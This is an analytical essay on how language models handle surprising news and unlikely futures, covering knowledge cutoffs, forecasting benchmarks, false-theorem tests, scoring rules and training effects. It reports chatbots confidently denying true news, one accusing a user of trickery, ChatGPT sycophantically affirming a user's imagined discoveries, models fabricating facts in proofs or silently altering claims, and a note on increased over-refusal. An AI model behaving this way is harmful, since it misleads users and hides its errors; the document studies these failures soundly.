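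The false claims are also unlike most real failures. Researchers or language models made them up, often by changing one detail of a true claim, whereas a technology that fails in practice usually has sincere backers, a detailed design and some encouraging data. A model that can spot an altered melting point might still accept a well-argued proposal for a machine that will never work.

To test how models judge large technologies, researchers would have to pose questions as they stood decades ago, but current models are trained on text that includes what happened next. Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Some researchers instead train models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in that year. A larger model, Talkie, was trained only on text published before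 1930.

Researchers could ask Talkie whether atomic power was feasible, and ask the same about schemes from that period that failed. But Talkie is much weaker than current models because it has only 13 billion parameters and was trained on far less text. Its mistakes would be hard to interpret, since they might reflect poor reasoning in general rather than too much trust in precedent.

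## How language models treat surprising news and unlikely futures

Talkie's training text stops in 1930, but every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Users often ask about events that happened after the cutoff or have not happened yet. In both cases, the model's training data contains no instance of the event.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

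Early on January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) had reported the capture for the Associated Press by 8:35 a.m. Eastern time. A little before 9, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

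When asked about the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It said that Maduro was still in power and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture. Claude expressed doubt at first, then searched the web and confirmed the report, as WIRED describes in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Gemini also confirmed the capture.

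### Why ChatGPT denied it

ChatGPT's memory ended too early, it did not search, and it treated the gap in its memory as proof that nothing had happened.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because of knowledge cutoffs, but Claude also had a cutoff and still answered correctly. The version of ChatGPT WIRED used had a cutoff in September 2024, 15 months before the raid, so its training data could not have included the capture.

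CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the error to a failure to search. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI had almost certainly not retrained the model in between. Searches cost money and slow down answers, so chatbots use automated routing to decide when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing power on the answer. If the system flagged the question because it sounded implausible, then it would check surprising news less thoroughly than other news.

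In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects that OpenAI patched the problem, because ChatGPT answered him correctly a couple of hours after WIRED's test. An ordinary web search by ChatGPT would explain the correct answer equally well.

The training cutoff and the missing search don't explain why ChatGPT was so sure. Without a search, it should have said that it didn't know whether the capture had happened. Its training data would contain no report of the capture in either case, so the missing report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for or against the capture.

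The user's question, however, was evidence that the event had happened. Suppose that in September 2024 there was a 1% chance that the United States would capture Maduro within 15 months, and that people would be 1,000 times as likely to ask why it had captured him if it really had. The question then raises the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. If hoaxes and hypothetical questions are common, the ratio might be only ten, which gives about 9%. Both probabilities are too high to justify answering "That didn't happen" and high enough to justify a search that takes a few seconds.

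One commenter on Slashdot sympathized with the models, because people at the turn of the century would not have believed the day's news either. Hume made a similar excuse for the Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. Unlike the prince, ChatGPT had a quick way to check. CJR points out that a confident denial can persuade users who have simply read the news that someone has manipulated them.

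### Other true reports that models doubted

Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it the day before its release in November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model had no internet access, and its training data ran only through 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, then apologized once it could search. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the model was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, it described the text in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario".

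A model that has been told the date may state it correctly and still treat last month's events as lying in the future. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gave models many different dates. When asked directly, the models stated the year they were given 95% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed to match in fewer than 2% of cases.

A lack of news reports is sometimes a good reason to doubt that an event happened. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that rejected a video of an asteroid hitting the Moon, on the grounds that such an event would have been news everywhere. A search found no reports, and the video was fake. But a model in the same study also rejected a real construction accident, in which a steel bar impaled someone, as "highly improbable". Rare accidents happen somewhere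 every day, and most never make international news, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence against an accident than against an asteroid impact.

These cases don't show how often models reject true news. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on recent ones, but these scores don't separate true claims it rejected from false claims it accepted. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 3.

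### AI and the best human forecasters

A search can supply evidence about a future event but not its outcome. Testing models on past events is risky because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns, a model may know about things that happened up to a few months after its stated cutoff. Better tests use questions about events that have not happened yet and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

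ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasters on two kinds of questions. Half concern data series such as stock prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, but the institute cautioned that the results are more consistent with equal skill than with an AI lead.

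Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this claim of parity in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Its main objections were:

- The human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute agrees that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate.
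- Many market questions are ordinary. One asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.
- The AI systems may be copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would deal with the first objection.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices that the forecasters could see. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

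An AI advisor should use a market price when there is one. But many questions about new technology have no market, so the advisor would have to answer them without the prices that raised these scores so much.

Results on the forecasting site Metaculus were less favorable to AI. Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reviews them. In May, standard models were close to the combined forecast of the site's users but well behind its professional forecasters. Specialized systems did better. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's AI was 40th, so luck evidently matters a lot. Alexander reasonably concluded from the evidence at that time that the best humans and the best AI systems were too close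 to rank.

### What the scores show about strange outcomes

The scores provide little evidence about rare or strange outcomes. According to Dominus, half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered their outcomes nearly certain. A system can do well on these questions by agreeing with the market, even if it couldn't have spotted the few surprises by itself.

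A good record on surprises can encourage bad habits. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. It says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and did so in September 2025 by putting the probability of a rate cut at 100% while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. That forecast scored well because the Fed did cut rates, but routinely forecasting 100% is as dangerous as routinely forecasting zero.

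Alexander tried two AI forecasters on questions much less like the usual test questions. He first asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, since a new philanthropic project aims to end respiratory infections. FutureSearch's publicly available system gave a 7% chance after five minutes of research, which cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

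FutureSearch used both precedent and mechanism in its explanation. Attempts at a cold vaccine have failed for 50 years, and more than 200 viruses cause colds. The project's own plan puts products on sale in five to seven years at the earliest, and many people may not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness. FutureSearch also assumed that AI would not dramatically speed up research, so someone who expects it to should want a second estimate that includes that speedup.

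Nobody will know for years whether the three forecasts are right. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence, because all three forecasters could read the same history of failed vaccines and models tend to make similar errors, as Tu and colleagues found with laboratory results.

Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. He was dismayed, because his movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not reliable on this question, and noted that AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI.

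Alexander has a point about range, but the specialists mostly succeeded at predicting how capable AI would become, whereas a treaty depends on two governments. He also admits that he rejected the AI forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview. A 1% forecast can disappoint someone without being wrong, and it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell whether 1% or 2.2% is better calibrated. His account also gives no deadline for the treaty, and 1% by 2027 would be a very different forecast from 1% by 2040.

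### Missed escalations and false alarms

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whether deaths from fighting in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The study included enough cases to show errors in both directions.

For Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get heavy news coverage relative to the amount of violence there, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases. Violence escalated in five of those cases, including Israel in October 2023. A simple regression that used recent death counts, but not the country's identity, predicted all five escalations.

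The regression also raised 17 false alarms. GPT-4o was right in 96% of the 120 cases and the regression in only 86%, so a user who looked at accuracy alone would choose GPT-4o, even though it missed every escalation. The comparison was unfair to GPT-4o, which had no recent figures to reason from. With only a 4% base rate to go on, "no" is the most sensible answer to a yes-or-no question. A probability would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether GPT-4o put the chance of escalation at 4% or at zero.

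Llama made the opposite error. For seven countries with little coverage for their level of violence, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, it predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was wrong in 157 of them. GPT-4o, which had predicted too little escalation in the other group of countries, predicted too much in these seven. It predicted escalation in about 145 of the 210 cases and was right in only 32 of those.

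Nemkova concludes that the models classify countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting changes. Her second experiment supports this. She added the number of violent events in each of the three preceding months, which should have helped the models detect change. With these counts, GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had missed, but raised about 24 false alarms. In the seven neglected countries, it caught eight escalations, down from 32. The counts changed how often GPT-4o predicted escalation without making those predictions much more reliable, much as earlier papers affected models' verdicts on materials science.

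### Growth that stops

More capable models can be worse at allowing for the possibility that rapid growth will end. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) introduced FBSim, a test based on a computer game in which rival empires grow, fight and sometimes collapse. Models read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as an empire's population or treasury. Each forecast included a high estimate, which the true value should exceed only 10% of the time.

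More capable models made better forecasts for the nearest dates but worse ones for the most distant. Across 28 models, the correlation between general capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 to −0.42. Capable models raised their high estimates to follow the growth they had seen, and those estimates were far too high when a war or other shock ended the growth.

Fast growth matters because extending it produces a large error if the growth stops. Suppose an epidemic has gone from 100 cases a week to 200, 400 and 800. Five more doublings would bring it to 25,600, so if it stops at 1,600, a forecaster who extends the trend is too high by 24,000. If cases had instead risen by 100 a week, from 100 to 400, the trend would reach 900 five weeks later, and stopping at 500 would leave an error of only 400. Merrill and colleagues confirmed the importance of fast growth with simulated data. More capable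 models did worse on epidemics that an intervention cut short, but better on series that rose in a straight line before a similar fall.

The effect also appeared in 1,339 real U.S. measles seasons between 1928 and 1962, which the researchers did not select for severity. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (+0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Telling the models that the numbers described a contagious disease nearly removed the problem at 20 weeks, presumably because they could then account for epidemics peaking.

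The models could identify past episodes of hyperinflation when asked, but naming the episode did not improve their forecasts. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize prices in 1980s Brazil, then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

Opus 4.6 was the strongest model tested, and stronger ones now exist. The researchers also chose the hyperinflation cases because the growth had ended, so those cases can't be used to estimate how often the error occurs. But ForecastBench scores would not show whether newer models still make the error, because the benchmark uses yes-or-no questions, and more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

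### More news, higher forecasts

Searching would have prevented ChatGPT's mistake in January, but it can make forecasts of future events worse. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small open models on 500 questions, 15% of which resolved to "yes". One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, forecast 33% on average without news and 49% with it. Its forecasts rose with the number of articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. Always answering 15% would have been more accurate than any of the models.

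The likely reason is that people write about things that might happen and seldom about things that won't. An article saying that a company could fail may appear nearly as often for companies that survive as for those that fail, which would make it weak evidence of failure, with a likelihood ratio close to one. The models treated such coverage as strong evidence that the event would happen. In a separate experiment, fabricated articles also easily moved the forecasts.

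Larger models have made the same mistake in individual cases. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions with and without recent news. Without the news, one model cited precedent and correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines describing such an increase as likely, it predicted that they would.

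News can also lower a forecast. Without news, a model correctly predicted that applications for MATS would open in March, because it treated MATS as an academic program with a regular schedule. When given search results, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, an event with the same initials, the model predicted that applications would not open that month.

Overall, news slightly lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, but raised GPT-5's from 63% to 66%. GPT-5 was the newest of the four, so stronger models may handle news better. However, the gain was only five questions out of 150.

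### Whether models have one consistent bias

Language models err both by dismissing the unusual and by accepting it too readily. In the conflict study, GPT-4o alone made both errors, depending on the country.

A better explanation is that models often give too much weight to whatever information they have, such as training data that ended too early, a country's reputation, a rising curve or a handful of articles. The models that became less accurate after reading about experiments without results fit this pattern. But the explanation is still vague, because almost any error can be described as giving something too much weight. To test it, researchers would need to keep the question fixed and change only the evidence, as Nemkova did with her event counts.

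Trusting precedent too much can also cause both errors by itself. A model that extends the record will miss a sudden change after a flat stretch and forecast far too high after a fast rise. Telling an advisor to give the record more weight would help with speculative headlines about tariffs but could make the inflation forecasts worse.

Raising or lowering all of a model's probabilities would therefore fix some errors and worsen others. An advisor does better to ask what evidence it would have if the opposite were true. ChatGPT would have had no memory of Maduro's capture whether or not it had happened, the early weeks of a measles season look much the same whether the season ends early or late, and newspapers discuss many tariffs that never take effect.

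## Testing for wrong dismissal and wrong acceptance together

A test that counts only wrong dismissals would give a perfect score to a model that calls everything possible, even though that model doesn't judge any of the cases. The same is true of a test that counts only wrong acceptances and a model that calls everything impossible.

In real models, reducing one error can increase the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model flatters and agrees with users much less than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or dismiss the user too much. In coding tasks related to hacking, it refuses malicious requests much more reliably but also refuses more requests it should accept. Anthropic reports a shift the other way in Mythos 5.1, which declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more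 right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. None of these tests is about feasibility, but a developer who measured only one type of error in any of them would have misread the change.

### Chatbots that confirm imagined discoveries

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption and power a levitation beam. The New York Times reported that August that ChatGPT had encouraged him for three weeks. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept assuring him the ideas were sound. He gave them up after describing them to Google's Gemini, which told him they were almost certainly false. ChatGPT's repeated assurances added little evidence beyond the first, because they all came from the same model in the same long conversation.

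Shortly before this, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback, which made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Individual cases can't show how often this happens. Anthropic came closer to measuring the rate by examining 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. According to the results quoted in Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree or please, in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't measure the opposite error, which is discouraging someone who had a good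 idea.

### False theorems

Wrong acceptance is easier to measure in mathematics, where researchers can be sure that a claim is false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a language model turn each of 504 problems from 2025 competitions into a plausible false theorem. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then checked and reworded the false theorems. One original problem asks for every function on a certain set of integers that satisfies $f(xy+c) = f(x) + f(y)$. The only such function is zero everywhere, but the altered version asks for a proof that another one exists.

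All ten models tested often "proved" the false theorems, at rates from 29% for GPT-5 to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On the problems that required a written proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false theorems when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. If the same holds outside mathematics, an AI advisor is more likely to endorse a bad idea when it can't check the idea itself, which is common with unprecedented outcomes.

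Petrov and colleagues also edited conversations so that a model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. This raised the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 percentage points, which may help explain why ChatGPT kept defending ideas it had helped Brooks develop. Telling models to check each problem before solving it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points. But the improvement came mainly from answers in which the model corrected the theorem without telling the user, who may never learn that the original claim was false.

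Mathematicians who graded proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) described examples of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up facts to try to prove a false statement about networks. GPT-5 Pro correctly labeled the same statement false, then offered a proof of a different false one. On an algebra problem, o3-deep-research produced everything needed to refute the statement but still declared it correct.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, covers the newest models with published results on false theorems. Its BrokenArXiv test alters claims from the abstracts of recent research papers and tells the model to try to prove them. The model gets full marks if it answers that the statement is false or that it can't find a proof.

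| Model | USA Math Olympiad 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 61% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 on the false claims, although the two were nearly equal on the olympiad. A model can therefore become much better at resisting false claims with little change in its ability to write proofs. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which may do better.

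BrokenArXiv tests only for wrong acceptance, so a model that replied "I can't prove this" to everything would score 100%. BrokenMath partly avoids this problem by also counting how many of the original problems each model solves. But a model can fail to prove a true theorem without calling it false, so this count doesn't directly measure wrong dismissal.

A smaller experiment in *Beyond Benchmarks* measures both errors. The researchers gave three models 56 research claims, each in its true and its altered form, and asked whether each statement was true or false.

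| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 39% |
| GLM 5.1 | 37% | 51% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 47% | 59% |

All three models accepted false statements more often than they rejected true ones. Gemini accepted 81% of true statements and 39% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about two, so its acceptance was only weak evidence that a statement was true. Step 3.5 Flash accepted false statements slightly more often than true ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that a statement was true.

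The wording of the request also affects the results. Gemini scored 14% on the same false statements when told to prove them, but recognized 61% of them as false when asked whether they were true. Part of the difference is luck, since a true-or-false guess is right half the time. Letting Gemini criticize and revise its proofs raised the 14% to 35%. The models mostly tried to repair their flawed proofs instead of rejecting the statements.

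Models can also make the opposite error in mathematics. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either call it too hard or invent a solution.

### Scoring a probability

A true-or-false test can't distinguish an advisor that says 2% from one that says "impossible". That requires a scoring rule such as the Brier score or the logarithmic score. For a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ (1 or 0), the penalties are

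$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{logarithmic} = -\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Under both rules, a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability. The rules differ in how much they penalize other answers. If an event's true chance is $q$, the average Brier penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. If an event has a true chance of 2%, a forecast of 0% adds only $0.02^2$, or 0.0004, to an unavoidable penalty of 0.0196.

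| Forecast for a 2% event | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | unbounded |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| 20% | 0.0324 | 0.153 |

Suppose a city faces a 2% chance of a $500 million flood. Forecasts of 0% and 4% would get the same Brier score on average, but they aren't equally good for the city. If it believes 4%, it might spend up to $20 million on a barrier that is worth $10 million, but if it believes 0%, it will build nothing. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts sharply because it gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the flood happens.

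Under the logarithmic score, one wrong entry in the answer key can dominate the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the key is wrong 1% of the time. The best strategy is then to never go below about 2% or above 98%, whatever the forecaster believes. Error rates of 1% to 5% do occur when software looks up the outcomes. Because of one such error, an advisor that correctly gives a perpetual motion machine one chance in a trillion could score worse than one that says 2%. People should therefore check the key by hand wherever a model gives an extreme answer.

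Calibration isn't enough by itself either. Suppose 100 cardinals are about to elect one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is clearly more useful. The Brier score reflects this, with a total penalty of 0.85 for the second forecaster and 0.99 for the first.

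Averaging scores over easy and hard questions can hide skill at predicting rare events. Take 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare-event questions perfectly but answers 50% to all the others gets an average Brier penalty of 0.125. A forecaster who answers 5% to every rare-event question but cuts the average penalty on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1, which is better. Anyone who wants to know how a model handles unprecedented outcomes should score questions about them separately.

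### How many rare events a test needs

Suppose a model says 2% for many different events, and researchers want to know whether about 2% of them happen. With $n$ independent events, the standard error of the observed frequency (its typical distance from the true one) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{n}}$$

To bring the standard error down to half a percentage point, or 0.005, $n$ must be $0.0196/0.000025 = 784$. About 16 of these 784 events would happen. Even then, the usual 95% interval, two standard errors either side of 2%, would run from about 1% to 3%.

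Small tests can favor the wrong model. If a test contains 30 events that each have a 2% chance, there is a 55% chance that none of them happens. A model that answered 0% every time would then beat one that correctly answered 2% on both scores.

The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. The outcomes of a thousand questions about AI benchmarks in one year are related, so they count as far fewer. Asking a model the same question several times doesn't add independent events either. *Beyond Benchmarks* ran its models four times on each test, which gives 224 answers to the 56 false statements. The margin of error on Gemini's 39% is about 6 points if all the answers are treated as independent, but about 13 if only the 56 statements count.

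### Leaked answers and unrepresentative questions

Collecting 780 outcomes can take years, so researchers often ask about past events instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways later knowledge leaks into such tests.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a test in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was no. A model could therefore infer the answer from the test's date. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection and 10% in another had flaws of this kind.

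Search engines also leak later information. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returns the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. The old pages are genuine, but the search engine ranks them using what people have cared about since. A company's standing instructions to its model can also mention recent news, even when the training data ends earlier.

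Questions written from news reports have a further problem, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance, so a model can guess that the answer is yes. A small language model from 2021, trained on questions from the same collection and given no news, answered up to 80% of four-choice questions correctly.

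A test can be free of leaks and still cover the wrong subjects. In an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and only 259 were about science and technology. A good score on that set is weak evidence that a model can judge a new reactor.

A model can also score well because its assumptions happen to suit the period tested. Suppose a test in 2023 asks about American politics in 2025, and each party has an even chance of winning the election in between. A careful forecaster allows for both results. A reckless one assumes that one party will win and answers every question accordingly, which gives it a 50% chance of an excellent score. If many models are tested, the top scorer will probably be one whose assumption happened to be right. Similarly, a model that predicted rapid advances in every technology would have done very well on questions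 about AI in 2026 but badly on green hydrogen. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several periods with different starting dates.

Testing only on famous surprises has a similar effect. Suppose 500 outcomes each seemed to have a 10% chance, and 50 of them happened. On a test built from those 50, a model that always says 90% would get an average Brier penalty of 0.01, and a model that correctly says 10% would get 0.81. On all 500, their penalties would be 0.73 and 0.09 respectively. A developer who wanted a model to stop dismissing new things, and tested it only on the capture of Maduro, the Riemann proof and similar events, would choose the most credulous model available.

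### A test for both errors

A sound test needs two parts, since physics can settle some claims today and only time can settle the others.

The first part would consist of matched pairs of claims that differ only in whether they are physically sound. For example, one claim might be that a clock powered by changes in air pressure can run without winding until its parts wear out, and the other that the same clock can do this in a dark, sealed room at constant temperature and pressure. The first is true, and the second would violate conservation of energy. A model will get the first wrong if it rejects anything resembling perpetual motion, and the second wrong if it trusts any ingenious mechanism. In some pairs the sound claim should be the stranger of the two, so that familiarity doesn't give away the answer. Specialists would have to write and check the pairs, as they did for the materials-science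 claims in SFBench.

Since wording changed the results so much on BrokenArXiv, each claim should appear in neutral wording, in a message from an enthusiast, and in a message from a skeptic. The model should be allowed to answer "I don't know", and the results should list those answers separately. Otherwise a model could lower both error rates by never committing to an answer.

The second part would use claims about the future that seemed unlikely when someone made them. Researchers would choose the sources and dates in advance, include every claim that fits, record the model's probabilities before any outcome is known, and keep every claim until its deadline. Fixing the list beforehand ensures that it includes the claims that don't come true. The list should cover several technologies and starting dates.

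A single outcome is little evidence against a forecast like 3%, so researchers should check how often events happened when a model gave them less than a 1% chance, and how often they didn't happen when it gave them more than a 50% chance.

The table shows how three imaginary models might do on 100 pairs and 800 dated claims, 16 of which came true. The dismisser gives every dated claim a probability of 0%, and the enthusiast gives every one 60%. The judge gives 10% to 100 claims, nine of which came true, and 1% to the other 700, seven of which came true.

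| | Dismisser | Enthusiast | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound claims wrongly dismissed | 95% | 2% | 15% |
| Unsound claims wrongly accepted | 1% | 92% | 10% |
| Correct verdicts on all 200 claims | 52% | 53% | 88% |
| Brier penalty, only the 16 that came true | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Brier penalty, all 800 | 0.020 | 0.356 | 0.019 |
| Logarithmic penalty, all 800 | infinite | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The dismisser scores best if the test counts only wrong acceptance, and the enthusiast scores best if it counts only wrong dismissal or only the surprises that happened. Overall accuracy on the pairs distinguishes the judge from the other two but doesn't distinguish those two from each other, although they would mislead users in opposite ways. On all 800 dated claims, the Brier score barely separates the judge from a model that rules everything out, while the logarithmic score separates them completely.

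Reporting the two error rates separately also lets users choose between good models. Suppose one proposal in ten is sound, and a second judge wrongly dismisses 5% of sound proposals but wrongly accepts 25% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the first judge would approve 175, of which 85 are sound. The second would approve 320, of which 95 are sound. A laboratory with cheap experiments might prefer the second, because it misses five sound proposals instead of 15. An investor who has to put millions into each approved proposal would do better with the first.

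## Training models to weigh precedent correctly

If a test shows that a model too readily dismisses or accepts predictions of unprecedented outcomes, its developer can try to correct it with further training. The right remedy depends on the cause. A language model first learns to predict a large collection of text, and developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and automatic rewards for correct ones. A model could learn to dismiss unprecedented outcomes at any of these stages, but the evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

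### How training could produce dismissal

Training text ends at the knowledge cutoff, so it contains no report of anything that succeeded later. A model might learn that anything that hasn't happened yet won't happen. This is plausible but unproven, and some of the text has the opposite bias, since journals publish few failures.

People who rate answers might also prefer a confidently skeptical answer to one that gives a 3% chance, but this is only a guess. The best-known case of feedback going wrong, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, made the model too agreeable rather than too skeptical.

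There is good evidence that rewards can make models overconfident. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, it was right 63% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 100%. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy barely changed, but its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) rose from 40 to 46 percentage points. But a model can be overconfident in "yes" as easily as in "no", so overconfidence alone doesn't explain why a model would dismiss unprecedented outcomes.

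One training method has produced a model that rules out some possible outcomes entirely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model called the chance "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered exactly zero. The model put 39% of its forecasts within ten points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly one or the other.

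Turtel and colleagues blame a step in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model forecasts each question several times, and GRPO makes the forecasts that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores, so small differences in score count as much as large ones.

Suppose an event has an 8% chance and the model tries two forecasts, 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast has a lower Brier penalty by 0.01. If it does happen, the 10% forecast has a lower penalty by 0.19. Without the division, the 10% forecast does better on average, because 0.08 × 0.19 is more than 0.92 × 0.01. With the division, only how often each forecast scores better matters, and the 0% forecast scores better 92% of the time.

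Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%, although some answers then turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Some extreme forecasts are correct, so the right share isn't zero. But a developer who kept the division, as the standard version does, could unintentionally teach a model to say "impossible", even with a scoring rule that favors honest probabilities.

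### Learning from resolved questions

Despite that failure, forecasting questions with known outcomes are a promising source of training data. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a question whose outcome is now known, and a date before anyone knew it.
2. Show the model only news from before that date.
3. Have it reason and state a probability, typically four to eight times.
4. Score each forecast against the outcome with a rule such as the Brier or logarithmic score.
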